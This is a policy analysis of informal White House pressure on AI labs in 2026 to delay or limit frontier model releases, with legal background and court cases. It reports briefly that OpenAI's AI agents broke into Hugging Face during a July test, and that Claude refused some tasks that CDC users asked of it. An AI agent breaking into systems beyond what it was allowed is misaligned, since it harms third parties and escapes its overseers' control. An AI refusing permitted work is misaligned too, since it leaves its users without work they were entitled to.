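# Informal Government Pressure on AI Labs as a Substitute for Regulation

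## What is jawboning?

In June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6, its most capable model at the time, to only a small group of companies because the White House had asked it to limit the launch. The request was not based on any statute or published rule. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* traced the request to two White House offices.

Jawboning is an old term in American politics for officials using informal means, such as a speech, a meeting or a phone call, to press a private party into something the officials cannot order, or prefer not to. Presidents have jawboned steelmakers and bankers over prices, and officials of both parties have jawboned social media companies over what their users post. In 2026 jawboning became the main way the US executive shaped the release of frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet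 reached. The same administration had begun by removing Biden-era rules that required safety reviews of such models, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*.

### How scholars define it

Legal scholars agree that jawboning is informal but differ over how much legal power backs it. Paul Verkuil, writing in 1980 about White House contacts with federal agencies, described a president who "may have the power to act directly" but prefers, for political reasons, to cajole or persuade. Derek Bambauer's *Against Jawboning* (2015) focuses on threats at the edge of officials' authority or outside it, and defines jawboning as enforcement through informal channels "where the underlying authority is in doubt". Genevieve Lakier's *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (2026) quotes both and defines jawboning broadly enough to cover both cases, as officials' use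 of informal means to pressure others, usually companies, into actions that the officials "either cannot or do not want to compel them to take".

The choice of definition matters for AI. Suppose the Commerce Department could lawfully use export controls to stop a model's release, but a White House official instead calls the company and asks it to wait. Verkuil would call that jawboning. Under Bambauer's definition, whether the call counts depends on how certain the export-control power is, which lawyers may dispute for years. Lakier's definition covers the call either way, so one can classify it before resolving the dispute over the statute.

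Writers also disagree about whether the word is an accusation. J. D. Tuccille, a columnist at the libertarian magazine Reason, calls jawboning "government bullying" in *Bipartisan JAWBONE Act Targets Government Censorship Threats* (2026). Will Duffield, in the Cato Institute's *Jawboning against Speech*, defines it as official speech that "inappropriately" compels private action. Yet one of Duffield's own examples is harmless. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, the Federal Reserve pledged to buy corporate debt if necessary, and the pledge alone brought private buyers back into the market. Lakier points out that much informal pressure is constitutional, and that some of it helps democracy by making powerful companies answer to public concerns. Her approach is more useful here because defining jawboning as inappropriate would settle the hardest question about the AI requests, whether they were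 appropriate, before anyone had looked at them.

### Kennedy and the steel companies, 1962

According to Verkuil, President John F. Kennedy's fight with the steel industry put the word "jawboning" into the political vocabulary. The word is older. Duffield cites the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who traced it to a wartime price office that lacked legal authority and could only condemn violators aloud. It refers to the jawbone Samson used to kill a thousand men in the Book of Judges.

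In early 1962 the Kennedy administration urged the steel companies and the steelworkers' union to reach a contract that wouldn't raise prices, and that spring the union accepted a modest one. On 10 April U.S. Steel announced a price increase of $6 a ton, or about 3.5 percent (Balcerek, 2016), and other large producers matched it the next morning. That day, in *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1962) called the increases an "irresponsible defiance of the public interest" and put the added cost to national defense at $1 billion. He also conceded that he had no general power over prices, which in America "are and ought to be freely and privately made".

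Kennedy then announced that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were examining the price increases, that the Defense Department was reviewing their effect on its purchasing, and that members of Congress were planning inquiries. He never said that a company would lose contracts unless it lowered its prices. When a reporter asked whether the government could buy steel only at the old price, Kennedy said he had discussed the idea with Defense Secretary Robert McNamara the evening before, but so many producers had now raised prices that the choice was limited. Within a couple of days, McNamara ordered the steel for three submarines from Lukens, a producer that had not joined the increase. The Pentagon would normally have split that order among several suppliers, including U.S. Steel, according to the Mary Ferrell Foundation's *JFK and Steel Bush and Oil*.

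Time reported that month that Inland Steel had refused to join the price increase and Bethlehem Steel had withdrawn its own. U.S. Steel and the other big producers had given in by Friday 13 April, two days after the news conference, according to Crossing Wall Street's *JFK Attacks the Steel Industry* (2017).

Accounts differ on what the companies had gone back on. Lakier writes of an earlier agreement not to raise prices, and Balcerek of a tacit one. Kennedy denied having asked for any commitment, which he said would have been "passing over the line of propriety", but in the same answer he said that the labor settlement had "provided for price stability—up to yesterday". Nobody wrote down the terms, so there is no text to settle the question.

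The case also shows how jawboning combines a demand with a threat. No law let Kennedy demand lower prices. The laws on monopoly and military purchasing gave his officials real powers, but for other purposes. Duffield notes that this mismatch between the demand and the threatened harm is typical. It makes motives hard to judge. Several companies had raised prices by nearly the same amount within hours, and a prosecutor with no interest in inflation might have investigated that anyway. At Kennedy's next news conference, a reporter asked whether the government would now "soft-pedal" the grand jury investigation in New York. If officials drop an antitrust case because the price has come down, they were using the case as leverage.

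### The offices involved

Four federal bodies appear repeatedly in accounts of AI releases. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), headed by Sean Cairncross, handles cyber policy in the White House. It briefed AI companies in May 2026 on the planned review of models, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), headed by Michael Kratsios, advises the president on science and technology. The Commerce Department, under Secretary Howard Lutnick, administers export controls, which allow it to issue binding orders that the two White House offices cannot. CAISI, a small center inside Commerce, tests advanced models for safety and capability.

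In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) describes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. By October the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan for three of the center's senior officials to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. By November officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), so the government's model testers now answer in part to the officials who ask companies to hold models back.

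The law discussed is American unless another country is named.

### Five steps from exhortation to order

Bambauer classifies government pressure by how strongly officials compel compliance and how clearly the law authorizes them to do so. CELE's *Jawboning and lawboning* explains that jawboning combines high compulsion with low legal authority. Real cases vary by degree on both measures, and the AI cases of 2026 fall roughly into five steps.

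The mildest form of jawboning is public exhortation. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to design a framework under which AI companies could volunteer up to 30 days' early access to powerful new models, as Fortune (2026) reported. Under one clause, quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the section does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

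Jawboning can be a private request to named companies that mentions no penalty. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, until American officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason given: "Because they're American companies".

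A request carries an implied threat when the company has grounds to expect harm if it refuses, even if nobody says so. Anthropic wanted to give more companies access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability that it had shared with selected partners. The White House said no, and Anthropic complied. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the government had any legal say in the decision. He thought it unclear what would have happened if Anthropic had gone ahead, but agreed that finding out would have been unwise. That uncertainty has the same effect as a threat. Recent events can also make a request threatening, so the same polite wording from an official could be a plain request in May and a threat by the end of June. The Center for American Progress reads the GPT-5.6 request in light of what Commerce had done to Anthropic two weeks before,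 while OpenAI, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, presented its compliance as part of its "ongoing engagement" with the government.

In a negotiated "voluntary" agreement, the government and companies bargain over terms that no law imposes. Earlier in 2026, Commerce announced that frontier labs had signed agreements letting CAISI test models before release (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). The larger example is the voluntary framework, the government's scheme for reviewing frontier models before release. By early July, officials were negotiating release standards with the companies (Stan, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, 2026). On 4 August, ONCD briefed more than ten companies on the framework in a closed meeting. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reported that the framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download,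 and that only the companies attending would learn its details (*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会*, 2026). Officials finalized the text that month and kept it from the public (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

A formal order is a command under a stated legal power, with a legal penalty for disobedience. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not quickly check every user's citizenship, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. The company disputed the order but obeyed it.

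| Step | Legal authority | Publicity | Penalty for refusing | Right of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public exhortation | None needed | Full | Criticism at most | Nothing to appeal |
| Private request | None stated | Low, unless someone leaks it or the company discloses it | None stated | No order to appeal |
| Request with an implied threat | Doubtful or absent for the demand, often real for the harm | Low | Unknown, and up to the officials | A lawsuit, if the company can prove the threat |
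| Negotiated agreement | The company's consent | Existence known, terms often secret | Lost goodwill or access | The company can usually withdraw; outsiders have no say |
| Formal order | A named statute or regulation | A written text exists, though not always a public one | Fines or prosecution | Whatever route the law provides, sometimes a narrow one |

Government pressure is most public in its mildest form, less public in the middle range, and partly public again when the government issues an order. AEI's *The JAWBONE Act* draws the same contrast for speech between censorship by statute, which is visible and open to prompt challenge in court, and informal pressure, which officials apply in private calls, emails and closed meetings. In First Amendment law, the line between persuasion and coercion falls somewhere in this less public middle range.

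A company's lawyers can look up the fine for breaking an export rule but not the consequences of annoying the White House, and a cautious board may treat an unknown penalty as a large one. An order against one company can also serve as an unspoken threat when the government next makes a request of another. After the Anthropic order, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, objected that the government "should not hang a Sword of Damocles over every lab's head".

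Even when the government issues a formal order, the right to appeal it may be weak. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to guarantee court review of any restriction on an AI model, no matter which legal power officials use.

### Pressure in place of a rule

Officials also use informal pressure as an ordinary part of making and applying rules. An agency may ask companies to hold off while it writes a regulation, and the request lapses once the regulation takes effect. An inspector may phone a firm to warn that it is breaking a rule, and open a case only if the firm continues. In both situations, a written rule exists or soon will, and the public can read it and a legislature can change it. Pressure is a substitute for regulation when it produces the conduct a rule would have required, but no such rule exists or is being written.

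*Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) studies a common form of jawboning, the warning that stricter rules will follow unless companies change their behavior. Such warnings can achieve a regulator's goals without any formal rule. Companies that give in remove the reason to legislate, so the more effective the warnings are, the less law results.

It is not always clear at the time whether informal pressure is a step toward a rule or a substitute for one. The legal scholar Tim Wu, who has defended some agency threats as beneficial, cites as one example the "Internet Freedoms" that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission urged on the industry in 2004. The commission followed up in 2005 by taking enforcement action against Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. Brito (2014) is skeptical of Wu's examples and finds them "rather remarkable"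 as models of good practice. But the commission's pressure at least led to a formal proceeding against a named company, with a public record.

In June 2026 the pressure on AI companies also looked like preparation for a formal process. OpenAI called its limited launch a short-term step while the administration worked out "a repeatable process for future model releases", and said that government control of access should not become the long-term default. A framework followed in August, but it had no published text, and the executive order behind it disclaims any power to require anything. The Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing, meaning that companies need official consent in practice though no law requires it.

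Frazier and Rozenshtein had seen the same idea differently in May, after Trump called off the signing of an earlier draft of the order about three hours before the ceremony. They thought a written voluntary process was far better than the alternative, in which officials get access to models through back channels on terms set case by case, which the former White House adviser Dean Ball had called "opaque and essentially lawless". Their argument is good for a process that outsiders can read, but weaker for the framework the administration adopted, because officials disclosed its terms only to the companies they had invited.

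## What has the US government asked AI labs to do?

Four US government requests to AI labs became public between April and September 2026. They concerned wider access to Mythos, early government access to new models, the launch of GPT-5.6 and testing by the British government. The government published only the request for early access, which is in the executive order of 2 June. Evidence for the other three comes from company statements and anonymous sources, which do not always agree.

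### Mythos, April to June

Anthropic announced Mythos in early April and shared it with about 50 partners through Project Glasswing, which uses the model to find flaws in important software. The company withheld the model from the public because hackers could also use it to find flaws. On 17 April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended a White House meeting that officials called "productive and constructive". The administration was seeking wider access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

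Twelve days later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), a wire story on that report, puts the planned total at 120 companies. About 70 of them would have been new, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which drew on an administration official who had spoken anonymously to Bloomberg. The White House was concerned about security and about a shortage of compute, the processing capacity needed to run the model for more users. If compute was short, new partners would have competed for it with the government agencies that wanted Mythos, which may explain why the shortage concerned the White House.

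Anthropic declined to comment at first. A spokesperson then told Axios that compute was "not a constraint" and that the company was in "collaborative conversations with the government on bringing additional parties in" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). The spokesperson disputed one of the reported reasons for the objection without confirming or denying the objection itself, but did confirm that Anthropic was discussing with officials who else should receive its product.

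On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organizations from more than fifteen countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes several weeks of close collaboration beforehand with the company's partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. The White House objection had therefore held for about five weeks at most, and the expansion was about twice the size of the one officials had opposed.

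The White House may not have caused all of the five-week delay. Each new member had to meet security requirements before it got access, according to The Star's *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026), and checking that many organizations takes time. The evidence supports the claim that officials at least contributed to the delay, but not that they imposed a lasting veto.

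### The executive order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the day Anthropic announced its expansion. About a month earlier, White House officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. One option was a formal government review of new models, but some officials preferred to give the government first access without the power to block a release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Trump called off a signing in May, and the order he later signed was close to the milder option.

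*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, instructs agencies and places no requirements on AI companies. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. Because the process is classified, a developer may not know the threshold, though the agencies can share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

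The same agencies had to design the voluntary framework, under which a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that receive the model early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. A lab that cooperated fully could wait a month before its first outside partner got the model, and longer before the public did. News reports, including *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), often described the period as coming later, before the model's broader release. The draft that Trump declined to sign in May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence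 Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. The signed version also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the agencies must consult.

Section 3 ends with the disclaimer that "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing requirement. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as the source of such a power, but the clause does not prohibit licensing under another law. Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* reads it more broadly, as explicitly forbidding an "FDA for AI", a comparison with drug approval that some officials had made before the May draft. Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal authority intact, and ten days later Commerce used authority of that kind for its export order against Anthropic.

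The disclaimer also does not apply to requests that a lab obeys without being legally required to. Under section 5, the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a company that thought officials had made the voluntary framework compulsory could not sue based on the disclaimer alone.

### GPT-5.6, June to July

The framework was due by 1 August. In late June, before it existed, officials made a very similar request of OpenAI, asking it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had already shown the government the model and its launch plans. An anonymous source told Axios that the request came from ONCD and OSTP, and that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic switched off its own models in mid-June.

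On Wednesday 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees about the request. He also spoke that day with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The press reported the request on Thursday, and OpenAI opened the limited preview on Friday.

Officials cited security as their reason. Axios's source said they stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, not because the administration had suddenly become more heavy-handed. In OpenAI's own tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the series, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. It therefore fell short of "Critical", the threshold for the most dangerous cyber abilities in OpenAI's internal safety policy. OpenAI added that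 such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave that uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. Because the company had its own reason for caution, nobody outside it can say how wide the launch would have been if the White House had not called.

OpenAI confirmed in its announcement that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. The announcement did not identify the offices involved or give the number of partners. The commonly cited figure of 20 partners comes from Bloomberg, according to The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*.

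Accounts differ more on what the government did with the list of partners. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that Altman told staff officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". Two days later, OpenAI put it more softly in its public announcement, saying it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI described sending names to the government and getting feedback, but they also write that customers needed government clearance. Altman's version is the most informative, because he was explaining to his own employees whom they could serve. If he was right, officials were doing customer by customer what the order of 2 June had not authorized as a requirement.

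Altman complied but objected. In his memo to staff, which The Information obtained and Axios quoted, he wrote that OpenAI had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model". He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. In its public announcement, OpenAI repeated the objection and argued that the process kept the best tools from developers, businesses and the people who defend computer networks.

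The White House offices had asked for the limit, but the Commerce Department lifted it after about twelve days. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reported on 8 July that the department had cleared the model for wide release after more testing by CAISI, and that OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer the center's questions.

The White House described the outcome differently. On 7 July it said that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release the model, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). Both accounts can be literally true, since CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and OpenAI made the final decision. But OpenAI had waited for an answer before deciding, and under the White House's account nobody in government was responsible for that wait. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic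 congressman from New Jersey, complained to Axios of "far too much confusion" about the vetting process. Altman told CNBC that it had been "a very productive process" and that the company would learn from its first time through. He already had his release when he said this, and he would need the same officials' goodwill for the next model.

### Was GPT-5.6 the first such request?

In April, the White House objected to expanding access to Mythos, which about 50 organizations were already using. With GPT-5.6, officials acted before any release. Axios reported that the government had never before preemptively asked an American AI company to restrict a model's launch, and other outlets repeated the claim. It holds only if "launch" means a model's first release and not a later expansion of access.

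In both episodes, the company had a model that the public could not use and a list of outsiders it wanted to admit, and officials kept some of them waiting without citing a legal power to do so. The Mythos objection fits this description and came about two months before the GPT-5.6 request. Dean Ball also dates the change to the spring, and Roytburg and Nolan quote his view that the country has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos. The anonymous source behind the Axios story described the GPT-5.6 request as "what's happening with models of that caliber", which sounds more like an existing practice than a new one.

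The GPT-5.6 request is most safely described as the first publicly known request to limit a frontier model before its launch, because earlier requests may have gone undisclosed. The Mythos objection became public through a newspaper and an anonymous official, and the GPT-5.6 request through an internal memo. If officials had asked a lab in 2025 to wait a week and the lab had quietly agreed, reporters might never have heard of it.

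### British testers, September

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK AI Security Institute. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Stan notes that both companies declined to comment and the White House did not reply. The evidence for the request is fairly good because it comes from officials of both governments, but neither company had confirmed it.

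The administration official gave two explanations. The first was that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the models went to partners. The second was that these were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A hold meant to protect US systems could end once engineers had fixed the flaws that a model had found, but a hold based on the companies' nationality would have no obvious end. The official also implied that this was a standing policy, but the administration had published no such rule.

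Anthropic appears to have complied before the request became public. It did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, as the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged. At launch, the model went only to a set of US organizations, whereas the June expansion of Project Glasswing had included organizations in more than fifteen countries. Anthropic wrote that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to reach more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. That sounds as if it was waiting for consent, though it does not confirm that officials had asked it to wait. It is less clear what OpenAI did.

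Leading labs had voluntarily let the British institute test their models before release. As well as choosing a lab's customers, officials were now trying to influence this testing: the White House asked the labs to give priority to another voluntary arrangement, with the US government. The outside safety check would therefore come later than it might have, or after the model was in use.

### Later models and the Super Intelligence Force

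OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, also had a staged launch, but the known reasons were internal to the company. On 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model and would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its own safety policy required (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The release had also slipped by some weeks because OpenAI paused its work after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test in July. OpenAI launched the model on 3 September, at first only for businesses (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026).

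The US government got early access to Astra as one of a small group of "alpha testers" with full use of the model's cyber capabilities, alongside organizations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). That is consistent with the framework that officials had finalized in August, but it does not show that anyone in government asked OpenAI to delay or limit the release. From outside, Astra's launch looked much like GPT-5.6's, so a staged release is weak evidence of a government request. Labs now have their own reasons to stage one. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes a stronger case of a lab acting for its own reasons, in which OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's safety standard.

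Anthropic's latest models are a similar case. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that limit it in risky areas, while Anthropic offers Mythos only to organizations it has vetted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* presents this vetting as the company's own program and does not mention a US review of either model, although the same page credits government approval for the return of Mythos 5 in June. For Google's Gemini 4, no request had become public by early December. If the official who described the policy in September was correct, it would have covered all of these models.

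Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, the week after he met the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, names the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as joint head, and Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Its announced task is to consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

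Although the Force consults AI companies, no request from it to hold back a model had become public by early December. Its membership still matters to the labs because it includes agencies with formal powers over them. The Federal Trade Commission can investigate companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and the order of 2 June gave the Treasury a part in designing the framework.

No requests after September are publicly known. Officials may have made fewer of them, or they may have moved them into the framework, whose terms are secret. When review is routine and confidential, a company has less reason to announce that it is waiting, and its employees have less reason to tell a reporter.

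### The four requests compared

| Request | Who asked, and how | Stated reason | What the lab did | How long it lasted | Confirmed on the record | Known only from anonymous sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not add about 70 organizations to Mythos (April) | The White House, in private | Security and limited compute | Anthropic waited, then added about 150 | About five weeks | Anthropic was discussing new partners with officials | The objection and the reasons for it |
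| Give the government early access to covered models (2 June) | The president, in a published executive order | National security, especially cyber defense | Labs negotiated the framework with officials | No end date | The full text of the order | Nothing essential |
| Limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners (June) | ONCD and OSTP, in private | "Mythos-like" capability | OpenAI complied and objected publicly | About twelve days | The request and OpenAI's compliance | Which offices asked, and Lutnick's wish for full testing |
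| Keep new models from the UK institute until US testing (September) | ONCD, in private | Securing US systems first | Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1; OpenAI's response was unclear | No end date announced | The institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1 | The request and the reasons for it |

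## Why do labs comply, and what happens when one refuses?

Anthropic and OpenAI did most of what officials asked between April and September 2026, although no law required it. Officials have many legal powers over AI companies, and a lab that refuses a request has to guess which ones they might use. Anthropic refused twice that year. In February it would not let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, and in June it would not withdraw a new model that officials considered dangerous. Each time, the government took formal action against the company within about a day.

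### What officials can use against a lab

Export controls work fastest because the Commerce Department can send a single company an "is informed" letter requiring an export license for a named item. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the duty begins at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation requires. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce does not publish these letters, which it had sent fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The rules also count giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so a letter can cut off a lab's own foreign researchers. It is unclear whether export law covers remote use of an AI model, but a company that ignores a letter risks prosecution while it argues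 the point.

Federal contracts give officials leverage over a lab's private business as well as its government business. A company that sells to the Pentagon may drop a supplier the Pentagon dislikes to protect its own contracts. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company feared that its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars" if it also lost defense contractors as customers, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). That is at least ten times the value of the agreement.

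An investigation takes up a company's money and management time even if the agency never brings a case. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News. Axios reported later that month that the commission was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and lead to changes in the design of its models. The commission's chairman also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so a lab that discusses its next model with the Force may be talking to the official who is investigating it. The commission may not have meant to influence releases, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer and a consumer regulator might have investigated the labs anyway.

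The government also has to approve some of the largest transactions a company makes. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission review big mergers before they close, and a company that wants to list its shares needs the Securities and Exchange Commission to clear its registration first. A delay of a few weeks can make a company lose a deal or miss a favorable market. Neither approval appears in the accounts of the 2026 requests, so this leverage is hypothetical for now.

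Officials' goodwill is harder to measure, but labs depend on it for prompt testing and for a hearing when something goes wrong. In June, technology companies wanted to know the administration's policy but were wary of pressing the White House in case it responded with export controls, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Politico. An adviser to several frontier labs described them as "walking on eggshells".

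### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In fall 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and it argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

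On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If he refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's lawsuit in California, later noted that these threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that the company endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it. Hegseth's ultimatum was far more explicit than anything officials are known to have told a lab when asking it to delay a release.

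Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He also warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies began cutting off Claude that day, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. But on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new contract.

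Anthropic sued on 9 March, and Lin blocked the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had penalized the company without first giving it a chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum that an official wrote after two of the three measures were announced. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

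The Pentagon had made a parallel designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The court said Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", in a passage quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). It weighed that risk against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

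On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority relied on occasions when Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. It also cited a dispute over an overseas military operation that had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. On free speech, the majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

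Lin had treated similar evidence as weak. The refused tasks that government lawyers repeatedly cited in her court came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation consisted of a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had since told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

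The wording of the 2018 act also helped the government. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a system, while the statute in the California case refers to "an adversary". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The technology trade association CCIA also objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision left contractors less certain of what counts as a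 risk.

The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until then, the appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling addresses the boycott and the government-wide ban, which are much broader penalties.

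Anthropic's refusal therefore harmed it less than Hegseth had intended, largely because a judge intervened within a month. Government lawyers pointed out that the company's valuation had risen and that it had not yet lost its federal contracts. Judge Lin attributed this to her injunction. Other companies may still have taken the episode as a warning. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. Five civil liberties, policy and industry groups argued in *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026) that the designation, if it stood, would signal that the government would punish disagreement by any means available.

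### The Fable 5 shutdown

The June case was more like the release requests because officials started by asking. Anthropic released Fable 5, the safeguarded version of Mythos 5, to the public on 9 June. According to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

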